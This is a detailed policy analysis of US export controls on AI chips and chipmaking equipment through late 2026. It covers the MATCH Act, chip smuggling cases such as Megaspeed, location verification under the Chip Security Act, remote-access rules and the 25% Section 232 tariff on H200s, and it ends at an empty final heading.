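In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely. The US would have refused licences for China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most countries were in the middle group and could have imported only a limited amount of computing power.

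The basic allowance for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. Companies that met security requirements could obtain more. The rule also controlled the weights of some of the most advanced AI models.

The grouping caused diplomatic trouble, partly because it divided the European Union. Germany and the Netherlands were among the eighteen allies, but Poland and Portugal were in the middle group. Industry and US partners both protested, according to Morrison Foerster. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

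Replacing the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. In the meantime, companies did not know which parts of it still applied, especially where it had restated older guidance. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the old one, including the country allowances and the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule, which is odd because BIS has to administer it.

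One of the two main licence requirements that Morrison Foerster describes depends on the destination. AI chips need a licence if they are going to countries in three older control groups, which include much of the Middle East. The requirement now also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying US-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

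The other depends on who uses the chips. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. This threshold equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Linked data centres count together. Operators that already provide this much computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

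The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power Poland or India could acquire, no matter who used it. Its replacement drops that aim and focuses on Chinese access. But BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so it could add licence requirements for more countries without first extending its jurisdiction.

### Why equipment controls need allies

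US jurisdiction over AI chips is relatively secure because American companies design most of them. The chipmaking equipment industry is more evenly divided among countries. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites Semiconductor Industry Association figures for 2024 that put the US share of the industry's value added at 41%, and the shares of Europe and Japan at 24% each. If only American companies stop selling, Chinese factories can still buy many of the same kinds of machine from Tokyo Electron, and no American company sells advanced lithography machines.

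The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Its other controls concern deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, an older type that prints through a thin layer of water. Chinese factories have used these machines to make 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing the same wafer several times. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for the more precise models, using its power under the EU Dual-Use Regulation to add national controls. These rules did not cover two less precise models, the 1970i and 1980i.

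BIS closed that gap itself in October 2023. It set the de minimis threshold at zero for these two models when they were going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had put them on its own control list. ASML therefore had to apply for a US license to ship a machine made in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its list and took over the licensing, which barely changed the outcome for Chinese buyers.

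Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition and etching. The rules apply to exports generally, with simpler procedures for friendly countries, and do not name China as the target. Taiwan, by contrast, added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to send them strategic high-tech goods. Before that, restrictions on Taiwanese sales to the two companies depended heavily on American law.

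Dutch and Japanese controls rest largely on lists of products, which is their main difference from US practice. US rules also cover unlisted items, including simple spare parts, if they fall under US jurisdiction and are going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. Under a list-based system, a replacement part needs a licence only if the list covers it or another provision applies, such as one on military use.

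This matters most for servicing. Lithography scanners need regular calibration, software updates and new parts to maintain their output. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted American citizens and residents, whoever employs them, from helping advanced Chinese factories, and ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The restriction does not apply to Dutch engineers. Dutch and Japanese law can control the software and technical knowledge that engineers pass on, but neither treats every repair visit as an export, so Chinese factories can keep running machines they can no longer buy.

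### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave allied governments 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to American ones. US officials would then certify that every supplier country had done so, or list those that had not. BIS would have to assert jurisdiction over equipment from the listed countries, restrict what their companies could do with American components, or both. It would lift these controls once a country adopted its own, and restore them if the country later weakened its rules.

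The bill required controls on all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their precision. It also named three kinds of tool with narrower uses: machines that make the vertical connections through the stacked memory dies in HBM; cryogenic etchers, which cut very deep holes for flash memory; and cobalt deposition tools, used for fine wiring. The bill would also cover most other equipment in the relevant US control entries unless officials decided otherwise.

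A separate ban covered foreign equipment and servicing for all facilities of five Chinese chipmakers: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to the office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor. The bill included older plants because lawmakers feared that a company could buy equipment for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Existing foreign-owned factories in China were exempt.

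The bill could extend US jurisdiction to almost any chipmaking machine. Its de minimis threshold was zero, and a machine could qualify just by containing a chip presumably made with US technology, as nearly all modern chipmaking tools probably do.

Lawmakers softened the bill over the following months. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a committee amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etchers. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding a milder version to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

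| | Original bill, April 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for equipment | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Denial | Licence required |
| Minimum equipment covered | All immersion DUV scanners, three other named kinds of tool, and items already needing a licence for China | Two main entries on the US control list, plus some older lithography machines |

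To protect American companies, the June amendment also said that nothing in it directed officials to impose unilateral controls that allies did not match in practice. That limits the risk of American toolmakers losing sales to foreign competitors, but it is hard to reconcile with a threat to act alone.

The 2027 defence bill, which House leaders released on 8 December 2026, includes another version of the Act. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said this version was weaker than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools exported to China, which current rules allow. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the bill's late momentum largely to anger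 at Nvidia, although Nvidia doesn't make lithography machines.

### Pressure and its costs

The practical case for pressure is that voluntary alignment has left gaps. American Action Forum argues that looser European and Asian controls let foreign companies replace American suppliers, so American companies lose sales and China still gets the machines. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, makes the same point in calling for a level playing field. Past cases also suggest that pressure can work. TSMC dropped Huawei, and the Netherlands took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i within a year of the American move.

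Allied governments already control equipment themselves, so they object more to the method than to the controls. The Dutch government called the Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argues that allies should settle export controls by consultation (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). When European officials complained, the White House reportedly replied that the initiative came from Congress, which left the officials with no obvious person to negotiate with.

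IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates a 10% cut in the company's expected 2028 revenue. China now provides about 20% of ASML's sales, so if that share would otherwise hold, JPMorgan's estimate implies that ASML would keep roughly half of its China business. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose sales.

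In the longer run, extraterritorial rules give foreign companies a reason to stop buying American parts, though removing all of them can be difficult. After Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites advertised as free of controlled US parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The company abandoned the line in 2013 after some of the parts turned out to have been subject to US export controls.

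ASML would find it harder still, because it makes key light sources in California and would need years to design and qualify replacements. The threat is therefore probably strong for the rest of this decade, and weaker for simpler tools whose American parts have good substitutes. The threshold also affects the incentive to replace American parts. With a 25% limit, the German company in the earlier example escaped the controls by replacing a few parts. With a 0% limit, it would have to replace every controlled part, which would be much more expensive, but its American suppliers would then lose all of that business.

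Removing American parts helps a company only if its own government would then let it sell to China. If the Netherlands refuses an export licence for a scanner, ASML cannot sell it to China even if the laser is not American. US pressure that leads to Dutch and Japanese controls therefore does little damage to American suppliers. If those governments refuse to impose controls and the United States carries out its threat to extend its own, ASML and Tokyo Electron will have a commercial reason to replace American technology and, quite possibly, their governments' support in doing so.

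## Finding out where chips go after sale

A licence for an AI chip specifies the buyer, the location and the use. BIS reviews those details before the sale, but a server full of chips can be moved in a van and stays useful for years. Unless BIS can find out where the chips are six months later, it can't enforce its conditions against buyers who break them. Sales that need no licence raise the same problem, because a chip sold legally to one country can then be shipped to another.

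### Checks, visits and penalties

Exporters do most of the checking. Many US rules apply when an exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited destination or use. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a destination or use is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. A careful exporter checks the buyer against the government's lists, obtains a statement of the end use and looks into anything odd, such as a company with no history in data centres ordering thousands of chips. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, so it can be two or three sales away from the company that installs them.

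BIS can also conduct end-use checks, in which an official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that their use matches the application. It completed about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, across all types of dual-use items. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and, for fiscal 2026, $235 million of the $303 million the administration had requested.

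The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considers BIS under-resourced for tracking chips after sale. Its paper *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends more investigators, attachés in the countries that smugglers ship through, and data-sharing with customs authorities in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is the least promising of these because its government does not enforce unilateral American restrictions.

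With so few inspectors, BIS relies heavily on the threat of punishment. A wilful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the sale, and BIS can bar an offender from receiving American exports. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026.

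The departments also reported an eighteenfold increase in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, without giving a base figure. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to Huawei. If the comparison is between totals, penalties since January 2025 must have passed $5.4 billion, eighteen times that one fine, so the departments may have used a narrower measure.

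### Singapore and Malaysia

Once a chip is abroad, US officials need local police and customs officers to stop it, and those officers enforce their own country's laws. Singapore's export-control list largely follows what groups of supplier countries have agreed. Those groups have not adopted the American thresholds for AI chips, so sending a chip from Singapore to China can break US law without breaking Singapore's.

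Singapore has used its fraud laws instead. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. The authorities have also begun investigating the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed over fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). A fraud charge works only if somebody lied to the supplier, so Singapore would need some other offence if the supplier knew where the servers were going.

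Malaysia went further and used its export-control statute, the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or shipping them through the country has needed a permit. A company must also notify the government at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item if it knows or suspects the buyer will misuse it. The permit requirement gives Malaysian customs officers their own reason to stop a shipment, but it does not cover chips in Malaysia that Chinese customers use over a network.

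The US government has since threatened governments that "tolerate evasion". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore and Malaysia, lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. Both countries have to take this seriously because they earn a great deal from assembling and shipping electronics.

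### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the published estimates do not all measure the same thing. Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports and other public evidence of individual deals. Such a wide range is unsurprising when the evidence covers only deals that somebody discovered.

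The *Financial Times* examined sales contracts and company filings and found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, including the smugglers' mark-up, that is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. The same rate over a full year would bring in roughly 67,000 to 133,000 chips, which is well within the earlier range.

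CSIS cites a much larger figure of over a million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips reaching China through grey markets since October 2022. It gives no method or range, and the description doesn't fit smuggling, because the downgraded chips were the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence for most of that period. The figure probably counts legal sales, so it should not be compared with the other two as an estimate of diversion.

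If the median estimate of 140,000 is right, more chips reached China illegally in 2024 than the estimated 80,000 to 96,000 H200s that Nvidia sold there under licence between August and October 2026.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed became widely known in autumn 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, who had run the company until 2025. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

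*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men for allegedly conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The defendants are Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, and Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, former officials of an American server maker whom prosecutors first charged in March. The case concerns more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Servers of this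 type usually hold eight chips, which would mean over 8,000 chips in total.

Prosecutors also allege that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military and that the conspirators deceived US inspectors. No court has ruled on these allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are at large, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not a defendant.

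Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had produced "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and Nvidia later called the claims "debunked". In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

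Clean inspections and the indictment can both be accurate. An inspector who counts the chips in Megaspeed's data centres learns whether Megaspeed still has what it bought. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Servers that another company bought would not appear in Megaspeed's inventory, so neither a site visit nor a census would show them missing. To find them, investigators would have to compare several companies' records with the manufacturer's sales, and Commerce did not request Nvidia's records until May 2025.

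### Huawei's chips from TSMC

In the other large case, chips ordered in one company's name ended up in another company's product. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a processor die that TSMC had made. TSMC had supplied such dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denies any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

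According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million logic dies through front companies. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter in which the chair of the House select committee on China refers to "millions" of them. Huawei's later Ascend 910C chip combines two dies, so 2 million dies would make at most a million of these chips. Each die has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so 2 million would equal about 650,000 H100s in raw computing power, several times the median estimate of what smugglers brought in during 2024.

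The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule for contract manufacturers, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which established the presumption that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. This shifts the burden of proof, so TSMC now needs a reason to trust a designer like Sophgo rather than a reason to suspect it.

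Enforcement has been less certain than the rule's text. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the committee chair's letter of August 2026, that announcement left unclear whether TSMC still had to make these checks on designers outside China. In November BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, which strongly suggests that it thought the presumption still applied.

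### The Chip Security Act

Inspections and paperwork record only where a chip was on one day, or where somebody said it was. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit their products with a way of checking where they are after sale. His bill covered items in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list, meaning data-centre AI chips and the servers that contain them, but not consumer hardware. That definition would also exempt the H20, which BIS controlled by letter.

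The 2025 bill required location verification within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's text of March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the "chip security mechanism", which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. An attestation is only a promise about where the chips are, so if Commerce chose attestations, the Act would add little to the existing certifications.

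The deadlines also changed. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two texts:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if officials judge them appropriate | Commerce must require them within two years of the assessment | Commerce may require them within two years of the assessment |

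House leaders added the Act to the 2027 defence bill, which would give companies new duties to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. If the president signed the law in December 2026, the March timetable would bring the first mechanisms by December 2027 and stronger ones perhaps only at the end of 2030. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of data-centre chips about every one to two years, so two or more generations could ship before then.

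### Measuring distance by network delay

Of the options in the Act, a signal from the chip demands the least trust in the buyer. A server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

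maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. The vacuum figure is safer for enforcement, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

| Round-trip time (milliseconds) | Maximum distance through fibre (km) | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 |
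| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 26 | 2,600 | 3,900 |

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and checks their location from a landmark in Singapore. A chip in Johor answers in 2 milliseconds, so it is at most 300 kilometres from the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip that answered cannot be in Shenzhen.

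A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 26 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Johor behind a congested connection. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. Accuracy matters most near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there would leave part of southern China inside the circle.

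The location check has to be repeated, since a chip can be moved the day after a check. It also doesn't show who owns the chip or what it is used for. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its response time would be the same in either case.

### Cost, tampering and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could implement the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, so the claim rests on his recollection. However, his account comes from engineering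 discussions with a company that would have to implement the tracking, while the association made its statement as part of its case against the bill.

The cost estimates that CSIS reports also suggest that location checks are feasible. A firmware update would cost under $1 million, and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread across a million exported chips, the upper figure is $12.50 a year for each chip, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. CSIS also reports the objection that major design changes take two to three years. That would apply to stronger mechanisms built into the silicon, but not to a check added to existing chips through firmware.

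Routing a smuggled chip's traffic through other computers or adding delay slows its answer, which can only make the chip look farther away. Critics also argue that an operator could use these methods to fake the chip's location, but they cannot make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Johor. The secret key is a weakness, because anyone who extracted it could answer from an approved location while the chip ran in China. CSIS points out that the 2025 bill did not specify what would happen if an attacker broke the chip's protected area.

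A chip's failure to respond is harder to interpret than a slow response, because some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons and large operators don't run all their chips at once. The March text requires companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. These reports would give BIS a list of chips to ask about, but the list could be long and BIS would still need people to work through it.

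CSIS puts the most emphasis on the argument about privacy and trust. Foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company, and might turn to suppliers in Europe or Israel. CSIS compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US scheme for encryption to which the government would hold a key. That scheme damaged US companies' reputations abroad. Supporters reply that a location check collects no user data, and that the bill prohibits features that would weaken security.

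The Clipper chip is a weak comparison, because it would have let officials read private messages, while a delay measurement gives an approximate position. A European chip would not necessarily be exempt either. If TSMC made it with American technology and it met the thresholds, it would fall under the same control-list entry, and the Act covers re-exports. China is likely to react with hostility either way. Its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 in July 2025, before any tracking law existed.

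Rehman, by contrast, argues that the Act is too weak. The March text refers to "periodic" inspections, and an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive, or bring missing equipment back. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, would add random or very short-notice inspections, like those nuclear inspectors carry out. The word "periodic" doesn't forbid surprise visits, so Commerce could allow them in its own rules. The allegation that the defendants in the Megaspeed indictment deceived inspectors is a good reason to do so. Rehman also acknowledges that Commerce could act before the deadlines.

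### Renting chips abroad

A location check would not reveal that a company in Beijing is remotely using a chip in Malaysia. Export rules traditionally control the movement of goods, software and technology. A remote customer sends data and receives results without the chip moving, so BIS has ordinarily treated the rental as a service, not an export. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole and reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold such access to Chinese companies.

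The November 2026 rule deals with rentals indirectly, by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster explains that a data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved and the operator may have had no part in the original export. The licence is needed because US rules count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer.

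The rule still leaves Chinese companies several ways to rent chips. Its threshold of about 760 H200s applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a company could rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators. It could easily run a finished model on those chips, though training one large model across ten sites would be slow and awkward. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products or videos to show to users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the largest such systems, and the same chips can train a language model. To police the exemption, BIS would need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are.

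A rule that applies only to exports, re-exports and foreign transfers does not cover chips that stay inside the United States either, such as those delivered to a data centre in Texas. CSIS warns that Chinese developers can rent access to such chips from American cloud providers, and recommends that the providers verify their customers as banks do.

The 2027 defence bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access itself, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. That would make it harder for a later administration to drop the restriction the way the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The requirement could also cover data centres in the United States, if the licence applies to the customer's access and does not depend on a shipment.

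Enforcing such a licence should in one respect be easier than finding smuggled hardware, because a cloud provider continues to see its customer's account and payments and can cut off access the day it discovers a problem. But a customer can hide behind a front company when it rents chips, just as it can when it buys them, and the provider loses revenue if it screens customers strictly. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, it was selling access to the customers it should have been screening.

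## Tariffs and payments in exchange for export permission

Most conditions on a US chip licence concern the chip, the buyer or the use. In August 2025 the Trump administration also began asking for money, and since January 2026 it has charged a 25% import tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. It issues the licences under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) but charges the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which Congress wrote to deal with imports.

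### How Section 232 works

A president can use Section 232 only after an investigation. The Commerce Secretary has 270 days to study a product and report whether imports of it threaten national security, including through economic harm that weakens the country. If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do.

The statute lets the president "adjust the imports" without specifying a method, so the remedy can be a quota, a tariff or a negotiated agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court accepted in 1976 that this power includes charging fees. Trump has used it to tax imports of steel, cars, copper, timber and other goods.

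The chip investigation began in April 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Trump the report on 22 December. Trump acted on it on 14 January 2026 with Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Lutnick found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. The report recommended an immediate 25% tariff on a narrow group of AI chips, followed by broader semiconductor tariffs once trade negotiations had ended.

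### From a revenue share to a tariff

The administration first tried to charge for export permission without any such procedure. In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their sales of certain AI chips to China, which for Nvidia meant the H20. According to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators under oath in December 2026 that the company had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". His testimony doesn't establish whether Nvidia ever paid, but the sum would have been small, since 15% of the roughly $50 million of H20s it sold in the following quarter is about $7.5 million.

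Trump asked for a higher percentage for the H200. *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026) cites testimony by Jensen Huang that Trump first asked for 50%, Huang offered 15% and Trump settled on 25%.

Section 232 gave the 25% payment the statutory basis that Teter had found missing from the earlier payment. But a tariff applies only to imports, so the arrangement depends on the January 2026 licensing rule, which routes H200s from Taiwan through the United States. Teo's *2026 AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* describes a widespread view that the tariff indirectly collects a share of export sales that US law would not allow as an export tax. Huang told Congress that the arrangement was a regulation, not a revenue share or an agreement.

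### One shipment from Taiwan to China

Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s to a customer in Shenzhen and declares a value of $30,000 each to US customs.

1. The chips arrive from Taiwan. US customs charges 25% of their declared value of $30 million, which is $7.5 million.
2. An independent American laboratory tests a sample.
3. Nvidia exports the chips to China under its licence and does not get the $7.5 million back.

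An importer that re-exports goods can usually reclaim most of the duty, a refund known as drawback. Trump excluded drawback for this tariff, as he had for his earlier Section 232 tariffs on steel. With drawback, Nvidia could have recovered nearly all of the $7.5 million as soon as the chips left the country.

The payment is 25% of the declared import value, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia could properly declare $20,000 for a chip it sells for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price.

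Pillsbury also identifies a possible way around the tariff. Under a temporary import bond, a company can bring goods in duty-free for testing if it re-exports them within a set period. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) seems to leave this option available, since it preserves the special terms of the tariff provisions that contain these bonds. Customs officials could object that Nvidia is importing the chips to sell them and that the test is incidental. An exporter also has little reason to contest the tariff, since the same government will decide its next licence application.

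### Why the tariff mainly reaches chips bound for China

The tariff covers a chip only if its computing power (TPP) and memory bandwidth both fall within one of two narrow bands. The first is 14,000 to 17,500 TPP with 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, and the second is 20,800 to 21,100 TPP with 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Licence review for export to China | Within a tariff band? |
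|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial | No |

The bands fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X, the two chips the licensing rule names. They leave out the more powerful B200, which American data centres have bought in much larger numbers. This omission suggests that the main purpose was not to reduce American dependence on foreign AI chips.

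Even for the H200 and MI325X, most American buyers are exempt. Importers owe no tariff on chips for US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, industrial equipment or the public sector, and Lutnick can add other uses. The customs guidance uses a definition of a startup from securities law, under which a company can have more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

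Some domestic buyers would still owe the tariff. A data centre qualifies for exemption only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so an established bank that added H200s to a 20-megawatt site would apparently have to pay unless it could classify the work as research. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the tariff also applies to chips that a company imports and then sells to a country other than China. That company can usually avoid it by shipping the chips straight from Taiwan, but an exporter to China cannot realistically do so.

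The tariff has little effect on American buyers. Companies imported $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost no tariff on them, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centres, but much of that equipment probably didn't need it, because newer AI chips such as the B200 are outside both bands.

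### Emergency powers and *Learning Resources*

Trump had based many of his other tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The case concerned the "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries and the tariffs Trump had linked to fentanyl.

The chip tariff survived because it rests on Section 232. The Court cited Section 232 as a statute that, unlike IEEPA, authorises duties. A president can therefore still use emergency powers to block a transaction, but needs another statute to tax imports.

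The US Court of International Trade ordered refunds of the emergency tariffs in March, according to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade-promotion agency. Voronoi's *Charted* (2026) uses Treasury data to put all customs refunds from May to September at $134 billion, more than the $119 billion the government collected in those months. The Treasury does not report how much of the refunded money came from the emergency tariffs.

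The administration then turned to other trade laws. PPAI's *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker Summer 2026 Update* (2026) describes a temporary surcharge that reached its legal limit of 150 days in July, and new tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on imports from 60 economies. The administration said it imposed the new tariffs because those economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Broad tariffs therefore continued, although losing one statute slowed the administration and cost it a great deal in refunds.

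### Is the payment lawful?

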